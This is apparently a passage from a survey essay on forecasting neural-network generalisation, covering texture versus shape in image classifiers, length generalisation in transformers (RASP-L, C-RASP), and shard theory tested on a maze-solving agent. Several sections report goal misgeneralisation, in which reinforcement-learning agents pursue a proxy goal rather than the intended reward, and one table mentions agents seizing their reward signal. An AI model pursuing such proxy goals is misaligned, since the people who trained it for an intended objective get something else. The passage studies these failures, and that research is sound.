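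Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a classifier to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They added an input representing background colour and varied how often it matched the class in training. At test time, the colour always pointed to the wrong class. The more closely colour and class had matched in training, the worse the classifier did, although a simple linear rule based on the digits alone fitted all the training data. This counts against the view that training finds the simplest rule that fits. They also proved that, in easy tasks of this kind, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut if the data have neither skew. That makes the theory testable, because researchers can check the training data for the skews before training a model.

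### Texture and shape

The best-known example of a supposed shortcut is the use of texture by convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are image networks, such as ResNet-50, that apply the same small filters all over an image. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, while scattered findings suggested that surface patterns such as fur mattered more. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two hypotheses against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

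They used an algorithm called style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The percentages below exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
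| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The answer "elephant" is not strictly a mistake here, because the image contains evidence for both animals. Texture is a shortcut only if we assume the network should have learned shape.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because it was enough to classify ImageNet photographs. To test this, they repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 per cent. They also trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among the top five predictions 70 per cent of the time on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 10 per cent on the repainted version.

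The shortcut account predicted this shift in advance. If a network uses a cue because it works in training, then removing the correlation between that cue and the label should make the network use a different cue. The account did not predict that networks would rely on texture rather than shape when both work. Geirhos and colleagues later suggested that texture may be easier to learn, but they did not measure this separately.

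### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the transferred textures also contained colours and fragments of outline, and that texture covered the whole image, including the background. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. The point about coverage has some independent support. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks increasingly chose shape as the researchers faded the background texture.

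Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time from 800 ordinary photographs instead of making them compete. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to suppress overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to suppress local shape, such as the outline of a paw. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

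| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found that the important cue varies with the data. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

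These comparisons assume that each alteration does similar damage. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, while the finer shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which might cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage. They described every image with a fixed set of handcrafted features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

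damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. They suppressed texture by blurring the image and shape by warping it, and compared the two at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture after all.

This result is also inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching their strength, so the matching may not be the only reason their conclusion differed. In their check, blurring also removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the shape information, depending on the measure. And two alterations that damage the handcrafted features equally may not equally damage the features a network could use.

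### Why the verdict changes

A network can prefer texture without depending on it. For example, a network might give a category three points for matching texture and two for matching shape, then choose the category with the most points. When the cues conflict, it always chooses the category that matches the texture. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph, the right category still gets two points and the others get none, so accuracy does not fall. Geirhos and colleagues measured preference, while Burgert and colleagues measured dependence, so their results need not contradict each other. Burgert and colleagues disagree more directly with Jiang and colleagues, who also measured dependence.

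Measurements of whether a network prefers shape or texture depend on the test images, the scoring and the labels the network can choose from. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not agree on which texture a cue-conflict image contained. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 per cent and 20 per cent. When they let ImageNet-trained networks choose from all their usual labels instead of a short list, the networks identified on average only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures.

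Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with separate images for each cue, and scored how highly the network ranked the right label. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the new score depends on the categories they chose, which were ten that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Harder shapes or easier textures would presumably have raised the texture preference.

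| Measurement | Main assumption | Cue that mattered more to ImageNet-trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues (Geirhos and colleagues) | Both cues are equally clear in the image | Texture |
| One cue suppressed (Burgert and colleagues) | The alterations do similar damage | Local shape |
| One cue suppressed, damage matched (Jiang and colleagues) | Handcrafted features measure the damage fairly | Texture |
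| Separate images for each cue (Kim and colleagues) | The chosen shapes and textures are equally easy | Neither (ResNet-50) |

"CNNs are biased towards texture" can therefore mean several things, and anyone basing a forecast on it has to specify which one they mean. The cue-conflict score is a reasonable guide to how a network will classify an image of a cat with elephant skin, but a poor guide to how well it will classify a blurred photograph. Researchers still use this older measure. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, interprets results on cue-conflict images as showing that standard image networks rely on texture.

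### The moved coin

Shortcuts can also affect reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. The levels varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right worked as well as going to the coin.

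The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their formal definition requires that the agent earns little reward, and that its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary policy. They could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world, but this quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

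An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so its raw score can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference might be due only to the standard agent being better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner unless the reward had appeared over quite a large region in training.

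The size of the effect in CoinRun is surprising. Exceptions in 2 per cent of the levels were enough to change what the agents pursued, whereas in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks still relied on the simple feature despite exceptions in 5 per cent of the examples. The shortcut view is compatible with both results, but without a measure of availability it could not have predicted which result would occur in which experiment.

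Langosco and colleagues expected more varied training to help, and it did, but they did not predict how much variety the agents would need. They also expected agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one. But nobody had measured whether going right was easier to learn than going to the coin. After the agents had learned to go right, the researchers judged that it appeared easier.

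The researchers also had to work out afterwards what the agents had learned. To test whether the agents were heading for the wall, they made it permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. In another game, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, but a preference for the red line would have fitted the shortcut view equally well.

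The method of Hermann and colleagues could be used to make a prediction about CoinRun. Researchers could train some agents with a much larger coin, which should make the coin more available without changing where it appears. They could then predict that these agents will run past a moved coin less often than agents trained with a small one. If the coin's size made no difference, low availability, at least as measured by how much of the screen the coin fills, would not explain why the original agents ignored it.

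## Conjectures made precise for unusual and longer inputs

Researchers have turned two other informal ideas into claims they can test without first identifying the cue a network relies on. One is that networks make cautious predictions when an input is unusual. The other is that transformers can handle longer inputs than those in training if the task can be solved by a simple program built from operations that suit a transformer.

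### The best constant answer

Many researchers expect networks to be confidently wrong on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that outputs instead drift towards one fixed answer as inputs get stranger. This is the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input and always give the same output. They call it the optimal constant solution:

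c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and L is the loss.

Suppose the training data are seven photographs of cats and three of dogs, and the network outputs a probability p that the animal is a cat. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. A network that always answered p would have an average loss of

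−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. So the best constant answer is the share of each label in the training data. As the pictures get stranger, whether they show cats or dogs, the network's answers should move towards "70 per cent cat".

The constant is different for other losses. For squared error, it is the average label. For networks that output both an estimate and a margin of uncertainty, it is the average label with a margin as wide as the spread of all the labels.

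### Tests of the drift

Kang and colleagues tested the claim on eight datasets with three loss functions. They trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, artistic renditions, corrupted images, or subtypes of animals and objects that were absent from training. They also used skin images from patients in another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users.

A simple classifier, trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, measured how unusual the new inputs were. The score was its average confidence that the new inputs were new, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant.

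A simpler explanation is that unusual inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller. In a classifier with equally common labels, this would also push the probabilities towards equality. But in networks that output a margin of uncertainty, the margin should shrink if outputs merely get smaller and widen if they approach the constant. The margin widened, which supports the idea that outputs approach the constant.

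Kang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. Each layer of a network usually applies weights to its input and then adds some constants. They found that unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants mattered more. They also calculated that, with no incoming signal, the last layers would output something close to the optimal constant solution. Their proofs cover only a simplified kind of network.

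The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker. To make these reviews more different from the training data, the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the outputs would probably have been closer to the constant even if the reviews had come from the same people as the training data.

### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. One involved handwritten digits they had altered to fool the classifier. These were easy to tell from the training digits, yet the outputs were further from the constant than usual. The other involved networks that estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding random specks raised the estimates and moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect the networks had learned to treat uneven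 texture as wrinkles.

That is plausible, but it risks the same circularity as the shortcut view. A defender can explain outputs that approach the constant by saying that the strange inputs lacked the features the network uses, and outputs that move away from it by saying that the inputs happened to contain those features. The claim needs an independent way to predict which inputs will produce which result.

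It also needs a fixed measure of strangeness. If the classifier measuring strangeness used raw pixels, the yellow-pixel photographs would get the maximum score of 1, just as they had the maximum divergence in the Ben-David bound. But nobody expects a network to fall back on "70 per cent cat" because of one pixel. For images, Kang and colleagues applied their classifier to the features of a pretrained network, which a single pixel would probably change very little. They acknowledge that a high score does not always mean a network will do badly. For instance, a test set made up of one unusual kind of training example could score highly even though the network performs well on it.

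An older theorem seems to contradict the claim. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100 per cent for almost every input as all the numbers in it are multiplied by a larger and larger factor. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and once the factor is large enough, the input stays on one piece, where the gap between two classes' scores grows in proportion to the factor. If the gap is 0.5 times the factor, the network's confidence is 62 per cent at a factor of 1 and over 99 per cent at a factor of 10.

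The two results are compatible for images because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far they can be multiplied. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs made of many numbers, and their proofs assume inputs of limited size. For inputs without a limit, the drift can fail badly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks on the curve y = x² for x between −1 and 4. Beyond its data, such a network continues in a straight line. If it kept the curve's slope at the edge, it would output 64 at x = 10, far from both the correct answer of 100 and the best constant of about 4.3.

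### Whether the constant is cautious

The best constant answer is cautious only for some losses and datasets, so it does not always match the informal idea that networks become cautious. If 99 per cent of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, the best constant answer is "99 per cent healthy". A network that drifted towards this answer on a very unusual scan would give a very confident answer.

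Kang and colleagues use this dependence on the loss. Suppose a system earns 1 point for naming the right one of ten equally common classes, loses 4 points for naming a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. If it ignores the image, naming any class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. A network trained to predict the points for each action should therefore abstain more often as the inputs become stranger. A standard classifier should not, because abstaining was never the correct label in training. On four image datasets, the networks that predicted points behaved as expected, and the standard classifiers almost never abstained. Both kinds of network earned similar scores on familiar images, so testing on those images alone would not have revealed the difference.

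For fine-tuned language models, the constant may depend on only part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models facing unfamiliar questions default to the answers given in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 questions, 200 of them unfamiliar, and only those 200 are answered "I don't know". The best constant for the whole dataset gives "I don't know" a probability of 20 per cent, but the best constant for the unfamiliar questions gives it 100 per cent. Researchers could therefore change what the model does on unfamiliar questions by relabelling those 200 examples.

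### Programs that suit a transformer

A drift towards a constant is a forecast of how networks fail. Other researchers have tried to forecast when transformers succeed, mostly on inputs longer than any in training. This is called length generalisation. A transformer might train on sums of ten-digit numbers, for example, and face twenty-digit ones in the test. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that a transformer is likely to succeed under three conditions:

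1. A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, could do the task at every length.
2. Someone can write that solution as a simple program in a language called RASP-L.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

This rests on a version of the simplicity view, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. The choice of programming language is no longer arbitrary, because RASP-L is a restricted form of RASP, which other researchers had designed to mirror how a transformer computes.

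A RASP-L program processes a sequence using two main operations. It can apply the same operation to every position separately, such as adding 1 to each number. It can also let each position select earlier positions that meet a condition, such as holding the same symbol, and take the average, minimum or maximum of their contents. This second operation corresponds to attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier in the text. The language forbids loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also sets a maximum size for numbers. A program can check whether one position comes before another, or move one place along, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving a position number to find the middle.

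Under these limits, a transformer can copy a string of any length if no symbol occurs twice. After writing "c" in a copy of "a c d b", for example, it can find "c" in the original and write the symbol that follows, "d". This method fails on "a b a a b", because "a" is followed once by "a" and twice by "b". The transformer would have to keep track of its place in the string, which requires arithmetic on positions that the limits forbid.

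Addition has a similar problem, since the program must find the matching digits of two numbers, and it must also handle carrying. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the sum depends on the last digits of both numbers, but the transformer writes that digit first.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The obvious method, going through the string one symbol at a time, fails because it needs a loop. Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd also fails, because the total can exceed any fixed maximum.

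| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | None found | Failed |
| Addition | None found | No better than chance at five or more tokens beyond training |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance at five or more tokens beyond training |
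| Addition with labelled digits, answer written backwards | Yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training on more than 40 |
| Parity with written steps | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |

Earlier studies had reported that transformers struggle with addition and parity, so the conjecture was partly fitted to known results in the first four rows. The last two rows are better evidence, because Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to design new versions of the hard tasks. For addition, they put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7", and had the transformer write the answer from right to left as "b1 a9". It could then match digits by their letters and needed only the previous column to work out the carry. For parity, the transformer wrote down whether the count was odd or even after each 1, so it only had to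 do one step at a time.

The conjecture also implies that writing out intermediate steps should make transformers perform worse if the steps require a longer RASP-L program than the original task. Zhou and colleagues had transformers write out such steps, which seemed natural to people, while finding the most common symbol in a list. The transformers did worse with the steps than without them.

Another experiment compared RASP-L with a different measure of simplicity. The input was 20 bits, and the correct answer was 1 only if every bit was 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. A rule that used as few inputs as possible would ignore those five bits, and so would the rule of lowest polynomial degree, which other researchers had proposed as a model of what transformers learn. But a one-line RASP-L program solves the task by searching the whole string for a 0, and leaving out the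 last five bits would make the program more complicated. When Zhou and colleagues put a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. They note that fully connected networks, which have no attention, do not behave this way.

### How much the conjecture leaves to judgement

The conjecture is still partly informal. "None found" in the table means that the researchers could not write a simple program, which does not prove that none exists. They also do not say how short a program must be.

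The third condition, that the training data be varied enough, is the easiest to misuse. Addition with labelled digits has a RASP-L program even when the answer is written in the normal order, though the program is longer. Transformers trained on random sums in this format failed when a carry had to pass through many columns. Zhou and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training sums. A column passes a carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens a tenth of the time, so a given run of five columns would do so in only one random sum in 100,000. A program that looks only a few columns ahead would therefore fit nearly all the training data. Transformers that the researchers then trained on sums with carries of all lengths succeeded. In Lakatos's terms the adjustment was progressive. But Zhou and colleagues admit that they cannot say beforehand what variety a task requires,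 so anyone could use the same excuse for any failure.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random initial weights mixes together many computations, so training may not easily find the short program.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem. Zhou and one other researcher behind the conjecture took part in the work. The paper uses C-RASP instead of RASP-L. C-RASP has a complete formal definition, which makes it possible to prove that a task has no program in the language.

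C-RASP programs mainly count. They can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and test whether one count is at least as large as another. For instance, to decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, a program counts both and compares the totals. Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP so that programs can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating patterns in positions, such as whether a position is odd or even.

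Parity is again beyond these programs' limits. A program can count the 1s and compare the total with 1, 3, 5 and so on, but longer strings need more comparisons, and a program has a fixed number of lines. Huang and colleagues prove that no program can compute parity for strings of every length. By contrast, a program can tell whether a string's length is even by checking whether its last position is even. The limit on parity may explain why the transformers that Mészáros and colleagues trained did not learn to produce an even number of *a*'s.

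The theorem covers an idealised learning rule, not gradient descent. For each length n, the rule selects from transformers that can read up to n symbols and give the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 symbols. The one selected must have a complexity score within 1/n of the lowest among them. The score adds up the number of layers and attention units, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty that discourages accidental attention between distant positions.

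If a task has a C-RASP program, the theorem guarantees a length N₀ such that, whenever the maximum input length n exceeds N₀, every transformer the rule selects is correct on all inputs up to length n, including those twice as long as the ones it was fitted to. A limit on the complexity score leaves only finitely many algorithms for the rule to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, so checking long enough inputs eliminates them all. For example, if there are two wrong algorithms, which first fail at lengths 12 and 40, the rule has eliminated both once n reaches 80, because it then checks every input of up to 40 symbols.

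Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee does not apply to copying and addition. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input and Bob has the second. If a task meets the theorem's conditions, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But Bob needs all of Alice's half to check that his is a copy of it. If each half is 1,000 random bits, Alice must send 1,000 bits, while the logarithm is only about 11. Even a message some constant number of times longer than the logarithm would be too short for long enough inputs.

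### How well the predictions matched

Huang and colleagues used ordinary methods to train transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. Their results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions.

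One of the failures was on a language that looks trivial. A string belongs to it if its last symbol, ignoring any *e*'s at the end, is *b*. Older networks that read one symbol at a time do well on languages like this.

Someone who knew only that four of the 17 languages would cause trouble would have had a one in 2,380 chance of guessing which four. Standard measures of a language's complexity also predicted the results much less well than C-RASP did, so this was a fairly severe test of C-RASP against its rivals. However, many of the outcomes were not new, because other researchers had published results for transformers on the same 17 languages in 2020. Huang and colleagues also chose each model's size and training settings by trying increasingly complex options until one worked on lengths up to about 100, so they had already selected for some success beyond the training lengths.

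Later tests partly conflict. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), Li and Cotterell had suggested in 2025 that transformers consistently fail outside a smaller class of languages than C-RASP covers. If so, C-RASP predicts too many successes. But they had tested only three languages covered by C-RASP but outside the smaller class. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* tested many more of these and found that transformers generalised to longer strings. The training also differed, since Li and Cotterell's models classified strings as inside or outside a language, while the other models predicted the next symbol. The theory gives no reason why this should matter, so if it does, the prediction needs another condition.

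*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the method to checking whether a plan works, and predicts failure wherever a task contains parity or the "last symbol" language, even in a less obvious form. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes a variant of the method whose guarantee also covers vocabularies that grow with the input. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on copying, parity and addition from transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These results don't contradict the C-RASP predictions, which apply only to standard transformers.

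### What the theorem no longer covers

Zhou and colleagues' original conjecture was about ordinary training on a sample of examples. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to every possible input up to a given length, so it has no counterpart to their third condition and cannot explain why transformers needed sums with long carries. It also covers only transformers trained from scratch with either no position information or a separately learned code for each position. Huang and colleagues leave other position encodings to future work.

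In the conjecture, a short program was a reason to expect success, but the theorem gives the same guarantee for C-RASP programs of any length. The program's length can matter only through N₀, the point at which the guarantee begins, and Huang and colleagues did not say how large N₀ is.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, no procedure can calculate from a program's size a training length that is always sufficient. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains that the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. Both papers therefore study narrower classes of task. For one of these, the required length grows exponentially. If it doubled with each unit of program size, a program of size 20 would need training inputs of about a million symbols.

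The transformers in the experiments trained on inputs of at most 50 symbols. The theorem gives no guarantee at that length, so it does not explain why the transformers succeeded. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of. But for inputs of realistic length, the reason to trust C-RASP's predictions is their record in experiments, as it was for the conjecture.

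## Shard theory and the maze experiment

Shard theory is much broader and much less precise than C-RASP, which gives exact predictions about a narrow class of tasks. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published it in 2022 as an account of how people come to value things, and they expected it to apply to artificial agents too. Its best-known test used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes.

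### How shards form

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, uses the example of a friend's smile to explain the idea. Seeing a friend smile activates reward circuits in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The result is a shard, which influences decisions only in certain contexts.

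A shard can start as little more than a reflex and become more sophisticated. *Shard theory is it true for humans* repeats Pope and Turner's example of a baby that enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to model where it might be, because each of these led to juice.

Pope explained the link to AI in an interview on the podcast AXRP. He thinks the brain learns mainly by predicting its next sensory inputs, while rewards influence the result. Genes specify how the cortex is organised at birth, but he thinks this organisation contains little information about behaviour. Developers train language models in a similar way, mostly to predict text and then, more briefly, with rewards. Pope also argues that a system's goals need not match its training objective. For example, GPT-4's goal is not to minimise prediction error, even though its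 developers trained it to do so.

### Separating the claims

"Shard theory" refers to a collection of claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A shard is a set of computations that past rewards strengthened and that similar contexts activate | Definition | Nothing |
| A trained agent has several such influences, not one goal that applies everywhere | Empirical | An agent that pursues the same goal in every context |
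| The contexts of past rewards predict when each influence is active | Empirical | Strong activity in contexts unlike those of past rewards |
| Agents do not usually come to pursue reward itself | Empirical | Agents that seize control of the reward signal whenever they can |
| People learn most of their values during their lives | Empirical, about humans | Evidence that genes fix many specific values |
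| An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and little on its architecture | Empirical | Different values in different architectures after identical training |
| In advanced agents, shards that plan ahead will gain control, and may settle on one consistent set of goals | About future AI | No current experiment |
| Developers will be able to instil chosen values by choosing what to reward and when | About future AI | Repeated failures in simpler systems would make it less likely |

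Pope and Turner's definition of a shard is too broad to test. Training by reward strengthens computations that led to reward, and nearly every computation in a network depends on the input, so any agent trained this way contains shards as they define them. They also gave no procedure for finding or counting the shards in a given network.

One objection to the claim about human values is that twin studies find many human traits partly heritable. Even if that claim is false, the claims about artificial agents could still be true. The claim about architecture already looks doubtful, because LSTMs and transformers extended the same rules differently in the experiment by Mészáros and colleagues, although those rules concerned strings rather than values.

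Two of the claims also make each other harder to refute. An agent with a single consistent goal would seem to refute the claim that agents have several context-dependent influences, but a defender could reply that its shards had already merged, as the theory predicts for advanced agents. To rule out this reply, someone would have to specify beforehand how advanced an agent must be before its shards merge.

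### Whether it is a theory

Critics objected that Pope and Turner had a hunch and a vocabulary, but not yet a theory. The hunch was that the way people acquire values contains lessons for AI. The vocabulary might help someone state a theory later, but using it did not yet commit anyone to many specific claims. One could replace "shard" with "value" in most of the original essay and lose very little. In *Shard Theory* (2022), Udell calls shard theory a research programme with a basic ontology, but also thinks it makes several predictions about people and artificial agents.

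Turner largely accepted the criticism. He said that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake, because the work did not yet make precise predictions, but he thought it did make informal ones. For example, he expected an agent trained to go from the left of a maze to a red exit, always somewhere in the right half, to learn two influences, one towards the right and one towards red things. In a new maze, it might competently go right if nothing red was visible and towards a red square if there was one.

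He also argued that shard theory limits what behaviour we should expect. In experiments on obedience, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner's explanation is that they obeyed because the situation resembled earlier ones in which deferring to authority brought rewards. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to become especially obedient around chihuahuas.

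This is a weak constraint because the results of the obedience experiments were already known, and almost any theory of learning from experience would explain them. If somebody did become obedient around chihuahuas, a defender of the theory could suggest that a strict relative had owned one. Such explanations are hard to rule out because nobody has a full record of the rewards in a person's life. For an artificial agent, researchers can know exactly what earned reward and where.

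### The maze network and the advance forecasts

The agent in the maze is a mouse controlled by a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. The network takes the whole maze as input at every step but has no memory. The mouse always started at the bottom left and earned a reward only by reaching the cheese, which in training was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. Langosco and colleagues trained the network until it reached the cheese almost every time.

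Turner's team studied what the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. Each maze has only one direct route between any two squares. Many mazes therefore have a fork, which the team calls the decision square, where the mouse must turn either towards the cheese or towards the top-right corner.

Team members recorded their own predictions throughout the project. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing any results, Turner also invited the public to make forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), posted under his username, TurnTrout. He committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

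This was a better test than most informal theories have received, but some questions were about what the team would conclude, which made the team the judge of its own test. One reader answered two of these with "conclude what you want". Another pointed out that researchers can still explain away a failed prediction and keep a favourite assumption, and suggested writing down what to expect if the assumption was true and if it was false.

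### What predicted the mouse's choice

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the first results in a post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a paper with the same title seven months later.

In about 5,000 random mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues tried to predict the outcome in each maze from three distances:

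- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

A logistic regression gave each distance a weight and converted the total into a probability that the mouse would reach the cheese. On mazes not used to fit the weights, its predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". The mouse's choice therefore depended at least partly on the layout of the maze.

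The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was short. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not go even two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. This fits the claim that the contexts of past rewards predict when a shard is active, since every reward in training had come from cheese near that corner.

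The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was a more distinctive test. Suppose the cheese is just behind a wall, two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps away through the maze. An agent that preferred to get its reward sooner would consider only the twenty steps. Turner used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance would also matter, and testing this was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began.

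The first analysis supported him. But when the team repeated it on another 10,000 runs, straight-line distance no longer improved the predictions in some versions of the regression. Turner later said that he should not have made it a headline result. The paper still reports the effect, along with mostly consistent findings across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions. However, the small filters of a convolutional network might make it sensitive to visual distance whether or not it has shards. One of the public forecasters expected straight-line distance to matter partly for this kind of reason, but had already talked to the team about its results.

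Turner and colleagues expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, because such forks are less like those in training. Their regression showed the opposite, and they said they were confused. A reader suggested that a distant corner takes more effort to reach, which makes the cheese relatively attractive. The team later treated the effect as an artefact of overlap between the distances, which is probably correct, since the effect changed direction depending on which other distances were in the regression. But the episode also shows that a plausible explanation was available for either result.

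### Editing the activations

The team then looked inside the network for the source of this behaviour. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 32,768 activations, which are the numbers it computes from a particular input. These are arranged in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid.

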